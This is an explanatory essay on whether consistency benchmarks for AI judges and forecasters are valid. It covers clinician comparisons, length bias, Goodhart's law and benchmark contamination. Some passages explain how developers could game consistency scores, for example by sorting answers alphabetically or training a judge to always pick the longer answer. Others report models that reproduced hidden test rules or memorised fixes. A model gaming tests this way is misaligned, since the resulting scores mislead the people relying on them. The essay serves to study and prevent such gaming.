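$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Sage's highest correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.89. If each had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, the partial correlation between them, controlling for general ability, would be 0.42. If those correlations were 0.94 instead, it would be about 0.05, and consistency would add almost nothing to general ability as a predictor of accuracy. Thirteen models are too few to distinguish these two cases reliably.

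Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. A developer choosing between a small model and a much larger one can use consistency as a rough guide to accuracy, just as shoe size is a rough guide to reading across a whole school. The correlation is much weaker support for choosing between two leading models, and it gives no reason to expect that a judge will become more accurate if its developer makes it more consistent. (The forecasting results have the same limitation.)

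### Do some flips matter more than others?

Brocai and Becker dispute that consistency predicts how well a judge ranks things. They had six small models rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 pupils' essays by quality, showing each pair in both orders. People had already rated the texts and essays, so Brocai and Becker could tell how far apart the ratings in each pair were.

The flips were concentrated in the close pairs. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, kept its verdict on 96% of the school texts that were furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and on 66% of the closest ones. Brocai and Becker then checked how well different measures of consistency predicted the agreement between a judge's final ranking and the human one. This agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the far pairs, 0.25 with consistency on the close pairs, and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs.

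The last figure wasn't statistically significant, and Brocai and Becker conclude that the overall flip rate is too unreliable for choosing a judge. But their sample is too small to show that the flip rate is a poor predictor. The correlation is based on 12 data points, one for each of the same six judges on each of two sets of texts, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.86. When calculated for each set separately from their published results, it is 0.37 for the school texts and 0.83 for the essays. Much of the disagreement with Sage could therefore be noise.

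The rest may come from the choice of pairs. For the comparison with LLMBar, Sage's developers used their easy set, whose answers come from models of very different ability. The two answers in most of those pairs presumably differ widely in quality, and Brocai and Becker also found that consistency on such pairs predicts good judgement. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both fit the view that it is a bad sign when a judge flips its verdict on a pair with a clearly better answer, but that a flip means little when the answers are close.

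The practical drawback of Brocai and Becker's better measure is that they needed a human ranking to find the far pairs, and anyone who has one can check the judge against it directly. Sage's easy set suggests a substitute that requires no labels, which is to pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's and assume that the gap is large. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, since weak models occasionally give the better answer.

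In a simulation in the same paper, Brocai and Becker created artificial judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The final ranking got worse as more of the errors fell on far pairs. Two judges with the same agreement rate can therefore differ a great deal in how well they rank, so checking a judge against the human votes in a labelled benchmark isn't enough unless the checker also looks at which votes the judge got wrong.

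### What happened when doctors checked the judges?

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions they might ask when deciding how to treat a patient, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. The AI judges and the six clinicians then scored about 3,000 of these answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including logical reasoning, missing information and the likelihood of harm.

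The table shows the average agreement between pairs of raters. It uses a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A judge with itself, on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two different AI judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| An AI judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

Without the clinicians' judgements for comparison, the AI judges would have looked excellent. Each one was consistent, and they agreed with one another more than the clinicians agreed among themselves. But much of the agreement between the AI judges was on something other than what the clinicians thought, so it can't be treated as independent confirmation here, even though the models came from different companies.

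The judges' agreement with clinicians, a kappa of 0.22, is closer to human performance than it looks, because the clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.32. The clinicians' kappa was low even though pairs of them discussed their scores until they were within a point of each other on every criterion. Most scores probably fell in a narrow range, where one-point differences are enough to keep kappa low.

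Claude 4.1 Opus, the judge closest to the clinicians, matched them on 4 of the 11 criteria, meaning that its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. Matching tests how severe a judge is on average, not whether it can tell good advice from bad. A judge that drew its scores at random, in the same proportions as the clinicians, would match them on all 11 criteria. A judge that always scored one point too low would match them on none, even though its error would be easy to correct.

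The judges failed more seriously on demographic bias, such as advice that treats patients differently because of their sex or ethnicity without good reason. Almost all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion, although the clinicians saw problems in some of the answers. Like the trivial judge that always declares a tie, these judges would pass any test of repetition, formatting or paraphrase on this criterion. Adding a point or averaging several judges can't help when they all give every answer the same score.

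Williams and colleagues tried combining the five judges' scores. A simple average matched the clinicians on only one criterion, while a weighted average matched on five. They chose the weights to bring the combined scores as close as possible to the clinicians' scores, then measured the match against those same scores, so five is probably an overestimate.

### Is the preference for long answers gone?

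The clinical study also found a strong preference for longer answers. For each standard deviation of added length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. The prompt included an explicit instruction not to let length influence the scores. If some of the longer answers deserved their higher scores, the clinicians should have rewarded them too. A matching average guarantees little, since Claude was both the closest judge to the clinicians overall and one of the most swayed by length.

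Norman and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They suggest that developers no longer need to prioritize length when validating a judge that compares answers, but warn that they used only one prompt. The task could explain the difference between the studies, because a judge comparing two answers side by side may detect padding that it would miss in a single answer.

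But the correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02, positive or negative, even if length had no influence. It would be a remarkable coincidence for 17 of 21 judges to fall below 0.005. The calculation may have cancelled the effect out, for instance by pooling the two orders of each pair in a way that reversed the sign of the length difference but not of the verdict. Until somebody checks this, developers should keep testing for length bias.

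### How good a standard are the clinicians?

Williams and colleagues caution that disagreeing with clinicians doesn't prove a judge wrong. The six clinicians were general practitioners with three to five years of experience, and medicine often has no agreed answer to check their scores against. They also gave higher scores to answers written by other clinicians than to those written by AI. The odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as great for the clinicians' answers, a stronger preference than any judge showed for its own model family. This may be bias, or the clinicians' answers may have been better suited to a Rwandan clinic.

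The scoring instructions also matter. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 judged as well as doctors on all 34 criteria they examined. HealthBench has doctors write specific requirements for each case, such as naming the right dose, and the judge only decides whether an answer meets them. A doctor who writes down the right dose has already done the part of the judging that requires medical knowledge. The judges in the Rwandan study had to apply the same 11 broad criteria to every answer on a five-point scale. The two results are therefore about different judges, if the instructions count as part of the judge along with the model.

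### What would count as evidence of validity?

Construct validity is how far a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and record how their developers had dealt with it. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. (The reviewers' own verdicts were moderately reliable. When two of them assessed the same paper, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52.)

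The review describes several kinds of evidence, borrowed from psychology, that apply to consistency tests, though it isn't specifically about them. How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Showing that a judge rarely changes its verdict when the answers swap places takes little more than a large enough swap test, but showing that it is "reliable" or "good" requires defining those words first. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but that almost half of those definitions were contested.

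Content validity means that a test covers all the important parts of the quality it measures. A reliability test that only swaps answers leaves out sensitivity, so a judge that declares every pair a tie would pass. Adding items where the verdict should change would fix this.

Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality give similar results. JudgeBench and RewardBench do fairly well by this measure, since they rank judges in much the same order. Sage's tests do less well, because the judge with the fewest order flips ranked only eighth of 13 at matching its scores to its comparisons. If both tests are meant to measure a single quality, consistency, at least one of them also measures something else.

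Discriminant validity is the opposite requirement, that a test should not mainly measure some other quality. For a consistency benchmark, the most obvious candidates are general ability and model size. Developers could test judges of similar size, or check whether consistency still predicts accuracy after accounting for scores on a general exam.

A consistency score has predictive validity if it predicts something that matters later. Suppose an exam board tests ten judges for consistency this year, then has each mark next year's essays, which teachers also mark. If the judges' consistency scores predict how closely they agree with the teachers better than their scores on a general exam do, the board has a reason to use the consistency test.

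A test has ecological validity if it resembles the situation in which people will use the judge. Rwandan health workers wrote their questions in Kinyarwanda, so Williams and colleagues tested the judges in that language as well as in English. The average distance between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' was 0.24 points larger when it judged answers in Kinyarwanda than in English, while GPT-OSS's was 0.13 points smaller. Testing only in English would therefore have understated MedGemma's distance from the clinicians and overstated GPT-OSS's.

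## What happens when a public consistency test becomes a target?

Once people choose judges by their scores on a consistency test, developers have a reason to raise those scores, whether or not the judges improve. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to their forecasting test if someone trained a model to score well on it.

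A consistency score can still be useful after the test becomes a target. If a developer trains a judge to ignore the order of two answers, a low flip rate still shows that the training worked. But it is no longer much evidence of accuracy, because the correlation between flip rate and accuracy was found in judges that, as far as anyone knows, had no such training.

### Three ways to raise the score

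If a developer trains a judge on Sage's questions and the six answers to each, the judge can memorise one ranking per question and repeat it whatever order the answers appear in. It will then get a perfect score on those questions, but the score won't show how consistently it judges answers to new ones.

A developer can train a judge for a public consistency test without using any of the test's items. The developer collects thousands of other pairs of answers, shows the judge each pair in both orders, and rewards it when its two verdicts match. The judge may learn to compare the answers more carefully, or it may learn to pick the longer one, which earns the same reward. Testing the judge on new questions won't show which it learned, because picking the longer answer is just as consistent on those.

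The developer can also change the procedure around the model without changing the model itself. A program might reorder the answers, clean up their formatting, average several runs or adjust the probabilities afterwards. Some of these programs improve the verdicts, while others only make them more consistent.

### Sorting the answers alphabetically

Suppose a program sorts each pair of answers alphabetically before showing them to the judge. The judge then receives the same prompt whichever answer the user submits first. If it reliably gives the same verdict on the same prompt, order flips disappear. Even the judge that always picks the first answer would get perfect scores on Sage with this program. It would now always pick the answer that comes first alphabetically. Its choices would then follow a single coherent ranking, so its IPI would fall from 1 to 0 and its TOV from 15 to 0.

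Position still influences the verdict, but the order of the answers now depends on how they begin. For example, a judge might decide 70% of pairs on merit and pick the first answer in the other 30%. Suppose it compares two equally good systems, one that starts every answer with "Certainly" and one that starts every answer with "Sure".

| Procedure | "Certainly" wins | "Sure" wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
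| Random order | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Alphabetical order | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Both orders, with a disagreement recorded as a tie | 35% | 35% | 30% |

With a random order, the judge's position bias makes its verdicts noisier but favours neither system in the long run. Sorting the answers alphabetically gives the judge a perfect score for order flips, but it turns that noise into a 30-point gap between equal systems. It also lets developers cheat easily by starting every answer with "A".

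A sounder fix is to show each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Each answer then appears first once, so the advantage of being first roughly cancels out. This doubles the number of judgements needed and leaves some ties, but the ties are useful because they show where the judge had no real preference.

A fixed order makes sense when the order means something. For example, if the question is whether a revision improved an essay, it is reasonable for the program to always show the older draft first. Sorting is also harmless, but unnecessary, if the model has no position bias.

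Programs that clean up formatting are easier to defend than programs that sort the answers. If a program deletes extra blank lines before the judge sees an essay, the verdict can't depend on them, which is an improvement as long as layout isn't one of the criteria. A program can't remove position in the same way, because one of the answers has to come first. Sorting the answers only makes their position depend on another feature that the judge should ignore.

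Testers can expose the sorting program by putting a harmless word such as "Actually" at the start of one answer. This can change the alphabetical order, but it shouldn't change the winner. Testers can also test the model without the program and publish both scores.

The same trick works on probabilities. A program could answer every negated question by asking the forecaster the original question and subtracting the result from 100%. The forecaster would then pass every negation check, even if it gave a 90% chance to every original question.

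### What can leak when there is no answer key?

Contamination of an ordinary benchmark matters mainly because the correct answers get into the training data. Sage has no correct answers to leak. If a web crawler picked up its questions, the training data would contain pairs of answers without verdicts, so accidental exposure would probably help a model very little.

Although a test without labels is harder to contaminate by accident, it is easier to game on purpose. Sage accepts any coherent ranking, so a developer who wants to cheat can make one up and train the judge on it. On a labelled benchmark, the judge would have to learn the right verdicts.

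Many consistency tests contain something like an answer key. RAND's harness has an expected verdict for each item, and forecasting questions have outcomes, which leak into a model's training data once those data extend past the event. A developer could also publish a strong judge's verdicts on a public test, and others could accidentally train on them.

Liao and colleagues claim in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that contamination isn't an issue for their measure. They argue that if a model was trained on OpenAI's Model Spec and still contradicts itself on more than 40% of exchanges, the result is even more worrying, and that if it wasn't trained on the Spec, there was no contamination.

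This is a reasonable defence of a bad score. Memorising the rules doesn't tell a judge how to apply them to a particular conversation, and the test measures whether two procedures for applying them agree. But the argument assumes that knowing the Model Spec doesn't make a judge less consistent, and it could. A model that remembers the original ranking might treat "Be curious" as optional when it sees the whole set, but enforce it strictly when it sees that rule alone.

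The argument doesn't apply to a good score, however. If a future judge contradicted itself on only 5% of exchanges, readers would want to know whether its developer had trained it on the measure. Such training can work, since Liao and colleagues roughly halved Gemma's inconsistency rate with theirs.

They checked for cheating and found little sign of it. Training lengthened Gemma's reasoning about the whole set from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words), and Gemma discussed individual rules in more depth. That suggests it was reading more carefully, rather than just learning to answer yes more often. But they tested Gemma on held-back exchanges for the same kind of agreement that the training had rewarded. The results can show that Gemma hadn't just memorised the training exchanges, but not that it had become more consistent in other ways, or more accurate.

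### Does making forecasts consistent make them better?

The most direct evidence comes from ArbitrageForecaster, a program that Paleka and colleagues built around an unchanged GPT-4o mini. Given a question, the program generates logically related ones and has the model answer each separately. If the answers contradict each other, the program finds the coherent probabilities that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the probability for the original question.

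For a question and its opposite, the adjusted probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}}$$

where $a$ is the model's probability for the question and $b$ is its probability for the opposite. If the model answers 50% and 60%, the program returns 45%. If the model overlooks the word "not" and answers 90% both times, the program returns 50%.

Running the program once doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The program combines 50% and 60% into about 55% for the original question, and 60% and 70% into about 65% for the first paraphrase, so the two forecasts are still ten points apart. Paleka and colleagues therefore ran the program on its own output, up to four times.

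They tried only three of their ten checks, partly because of the cost. Using all ten would have taken 49 model calls per question for one round. Four rounds would have taken nearly six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question. One version of the program enforced the negation check, another the paraphrase check, and a third both. A fourth enforced the expected-evidence check up to four times, with a new related question each time.

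The table shows the average arbitrage score after four rounds on questions from news articles, with the Brier score in the last row. Lower is better for both scores.

| Check | No adjustment | Negation enforced | Paraphrase enforced | Both enforced | Expected evidence enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
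| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
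| All ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it enforced. Enforcing negation, for instance, cut the failure rate on negation checks from 43% to 9%. But five of the other nine scores got worse, and the failure rate on "and" checks rose from 20% to 65%. The forecasts as a whole became less consistent and less accurate.

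One possible explanation is that the program pulled many forecasts towards 50%, as it does when the model overlooks a "not". A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, failing only "but", conditional and double conditional. Those three scores rose the most when the program enforced negation. The Brier score also moved towards 0.25, that forecaster's score.

The individual rounds best illustrate Goodhart's law here, because somebody watching only the negation check would have seen steady progress. All the damage to accuracy came in the first round, which raised the Brier score to 0.204. The next three rounds cut negation failures from 33% to 9% but left the Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.201.

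Enforcing the other checks worked better. Enforcing the paraphrase check improved eight of the other nine scores, and enforcing expected evidence improved all ten. In the second case, the share of failed negation checks still rose from 43% to 53%, so the contradictions became smaller but more frequent. The two versions also improved the Brier score, by 5% and 6%. The effect depended on which check the program enforced, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

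Consistency may contribute little to the gains in accuracy. Both successful versions combine several forecasts, which reduces random error, and Yuan and colleagues got a similar improvement of 6.6% just by averaging ten runs of another forecaster. A fair test would compare each version with an ordinary average that uses the same number of model calls.

These results come from one small model from 2024 and a program that adjusts its answers. Training a model on the score could give better results if the model learned to think about related questions, or worse results if it found a shortcut that no simple program would use.

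### Has anyone tuned a judge to a public benchmark?

The best-documented case involves RewardBench, which tests reward models, the judges that supply rewards for training. It is closely related to the tests discussed here, but it measures agreement with labels rather than consistency. *RewardBench* (2024) already warned that some models may have trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the reward model that led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. They trained it on about 80,000 pairs of answers selected from 378,000 in public datasets. They later found that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. When they removed these and retrained the model, its scores went up, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the model's high scores.

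The usual way to remove overlaps is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the benchmark. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that this search misses paraphrased or translated items. After training on such items, a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on the benchmark.

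A developer can also fit a judge to a benchmark without using any of its items. Liu and colleagues made many choices about their data, such as taking the top 30% of maths and coding pairs but only 10% of the rest, and lowering the quality scores in two of the datasets by 0.1 and 0.05. Such choices are legitimate, but a developer who makes them by checking scores on a public benchmark can overfit to it, as with prompts. Other teams that reuse the data then inherit the overfitting, and Liu and colleagues report that many top-ranked models used their data.

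Some researchers try to avoid contamination by using new benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used benchmarks released at most a month before the model it started from, which left little time for the items to enter that model's training data. New benchmarks do not protect against a developer who trains on the same kind of check, because a new swap test is much like an old one.

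### How much do leaked items inflate a score?

Most evidence about leaks comes from benchmarks in maths, coding and general knowledge, where each item has a correct answer. It is only indirect evidence about consistency tests, but it shows how common contamination is and how hard it is to measure.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models, which haven't yet been trained to be useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding problems in HumanEval this way, including one with a typo from the original.

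The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. They call this the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Under the Anti-Hack score, ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the score also removes credit for items the model could have solved without having seen them. Readers can use the published figures to calculate how ERNIE did on the items it didn't write out.

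| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ERNIE would have scored about five points lower if it had done only as well on the leaked items as on the rest. The Anti-Hack score is 74 points lower. Five points may be an underestimate, because ERNIE may also have memorised other items that it didn't write out word for word. The results are good evidence that ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but they only weakly support ranking it as the worst of the four.

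The same researchers distinguish leakage of test items from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise for a benchmark without using its test items. To look for benchmaxxing, they ran two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the familiar tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with over-optimisation, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

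They also found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro knew the contents of hidden tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and didn't mention vocal ranges. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges for all four voices that the hidden test checked. While solving tasks normally, it stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. (An AI judge did the counting.)

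### Can anyone detect or undo contamination?

Few models reproduce test items so plainly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tried ten ways of detecting the contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on legitimate material plus half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks. This raised the model's average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% when it was trained on the legitimate material alone.

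At first, when given one question from the half that the model had trained on and one from the other half, the best method identified the trained-on question 89% of the time. After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, most of the methods became less accurate, but the contaminated model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model given the same extra training.

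When the contamination came at the end of training, nearly all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so its confidence no longer distinguished them from the questions it had seen. A judge trained on a type of consistency check would probably be even harder to detect, since it should behave the same way on old and new items.

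Benchmark developers can also rewrite the items, so that memorised answers no longer help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this, including paraphrasing, translation and reordering the options, on ten models and five benchmarks. They scored each method on two qualities:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D),\, R(M, D')\big)$$

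$$\text{resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D'),\, R(M^{*}, D')\big)$$

Here $D$ is the original benchmark and $D'$ is the rewritten one. $M$ is a clean model, and $M^{*}$ is the same model after training on $D$. $R$ lists which questions a model gets right, and $H$ is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. A method has high fidelity if a clean model gets the same questions right in both versions. It has high resistance if training on the original questions does not change the model's results on the rewritten ones.

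Fidelity and resistance are each easy to achieve alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, and replacing a maths test with a history test would give high resistance. None of the 20 methods did well on both, and none was significantly more resistant across all five benchmarks than the unchanged items.

Comparing results question by question can reveal changes that total scores hide. For example, if a clean model gets only questions 1 and 2 right on a five-question test, and a contaminated model gets only questions 4 and 5 right on the rewritten version, both score 40%, but the rewritten test may be measuring something else.

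Test items also have to be rewritten repeatedly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the items in a rewritten version of RewardBench can enter training data too, once they have been public for a while.

### Why do broken items make things worse?

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show that leaks and faulty items can reinforce each other. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

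That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve except by memorizing the original fixes.

OpenAI found such a case in GPT-5.2. One problem's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Separately, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word.

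OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is about faulty tasks rather than leaks. An automated review with a final human check found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and a separate group of software engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

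Even on the lower figure, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 72.6%, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so without memorisation, because some of the faulty tests accepted incomplete fixes and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

Neither audit involved a consistency test, but invalid items could have the same effect on one. For example, if a paraphrase corrects a weak essay's spelling, a good judge may raise the mark and fail the item. A judge trained to pass the test learns to give both versions the same mark. Its score then improves because its marks no longer reflect better spelling.

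## How can a benchmark be released without losing its value?

Publishing a consistency test lets anyone run it and find its mistakes, but it also lets developers train on it. Keeping the test private makes it harder to game, but also harder to check. The table compares six ways of releasing a test, assuming that a developer can inflate a score by having the model memorise the items, training it for the kind of check the test uses, or adding a program that hides the model's inconsistency.

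| Release | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Nothing | All three routes | Scores become weaker evidence over time |
| Public code, private items | Memorising, while the items stay secret | Training for the check, added programs | Outsiders can't inspect the items or run the test |
| Fresh items for each run | Memorising | Training for the check, added programs | Scores vary with the items, and some items are faulty |
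| Whole kinds of check held out | Training and programs aimed only at the known checks | Shortcuts that also pass the hidden checks | Critics can't dispute a check they haven't seen |
| Answers in the future | Memorising the outcomes | Every way of raising consistency | Accuracy scores take years to arrive |
| Planned replacement | Memorising, for a while | Training for the check, added programs | Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable |

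### Everything public

Full publication is best for reproducibility, scrutiny and equal access. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict from their study, with the judge's reasoning and raw response. Other researchers could then find out why the study's correlations between length and verdict were so small.

Some developers put a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters, in their published files so that others can find the files in training data and remove them. This helps only against accidental contamination, which does little harm to a test without an answer key.

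### Who can see the private items?

A benchmark's developers can publish the code and a few examples, keep the other items secret and run the test themselves. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a service of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit datasets that others can't access, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The first three tests involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). None of them tests AI judges, but the same arrangement would suit a benchmark that does.

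Access is limited, however. NIST started with results from one model, and in the first phase it will accept only "a very limited number" of further tests and models. It tests models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows, whereas anyone can run a public test the same day.

Items also stop being fully private when someone tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, therefore calls the test set it uses for commercial models semi-private. It keeps a fully private set for a competition whose entries run without internet access.

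FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows why ownership matters too. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. This became public only in December 2024, around when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders couldn't check.

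Epoch also planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding solutions is a sensible safeguard for a maths test, but a test like Sage has none to withhold, so its pairs of answers would have to stay secret.

Private items are also harder to audit. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released in October 2026 with a centre at NIST. The best models were right about 67% of the time, and Scale says it holds the data out so that models won't have seen them. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by reading them. If all 600 DualChem questions stay private, outsiders can't do the same, so they can't tell how many of the apparent mistakes come from faulty questions.

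A partial solution is to let an independent auditor read a sample of the items and publish the share that are faulty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, distinguishes what evaluators should tell the public from what they can share with trusted bodies. It also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer. Such disclosure would have avoided much of the FrontierMath dispute.

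Developers can overfit even to a secret test by submitting many versions of a judge and keeping the one that scores best, as they can when choosing among prompts. Whoever runs the test should therefore limit the number of submissions or publish every score.

### Fresh items

A benchmark can be fully public without its items being memorised if a program writes new ones for every run. Paleka and colleagues built such a program and used it to produce 2,621 forecasting questions from news articles, about events in July and August 2024. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them would usually be "yes". To avoid this, the team had a language model replace key names in some questions with similar ones. A search tool then supplied the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the team's tests.

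The same program could write a new set every month, but each set would contain some new mistakes. RAND's harness also generates its own items, and their validity problems show how much human checking this can take.

Fresh items also make comparisons noisier if each judge gets a different set. Suppose two judges both flip on 10% of pairs. If each is tested on a separate set of 500 pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 500 pairs and their flips have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error drops to 1.3 points. A good compromise is to test all the judges on one new set and publish that set afterwards, along with the version of the model that generated it.

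### Holding back whole kinds of check

Neither private nor fresh items help much against a judge trained for a particular kind of check. To detect such training, testers need a kind of check that the developer didn't train for. For example, if a public forecasting benchmark had tested only negation, a private "and" check would have revealed the damage that Paleka and colleagues' program did by enforcing consistency on negation.

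*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point that evaluators use 70–80% of a benchmark's items to adjust prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. This protects against overfitting to individual items, but usually not to the kinds of check, because the same kinds tend to appear in both parts. Developers of a consistency benchmark could split the kinds of check as well, for instance by publishing seven of the ten forecasting rules and withholding three.

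But the number of plausible checks is limited. The rules of probability are well known, so a developer can train for all of them without knowing which ones are hidden. A judge that always picks the longer answer would also pass hidden tests of repetition, answer order and transitivity. At least one hidden check should therefore be a sensitivity test, such as adding an error that should change the winner.

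Hidden checks can also be wrong, as in the example of the library's rules, so a judge's developer should be able to dispute them. The benchmark's developers could publish the general principle in advance, such as "layout shouldn't affect the verdict", and keep the particular changes secret until they retire the test.

### The questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. To write questions for this period, they gave a language model sample questions and topic tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA", removed duplicates, and had GPT-4o add the detailed rules. This produced 1,000 questions about events in or before 2028.

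Nobody can leak the outcomes of future events, but the questions are public. A developer can already train a forecaster to give coherent answers to all of them without teaching it anything about the events. The forecaster would get an excellent consistency score, and the problem would show up in its Brier score only after the outcomes were known.

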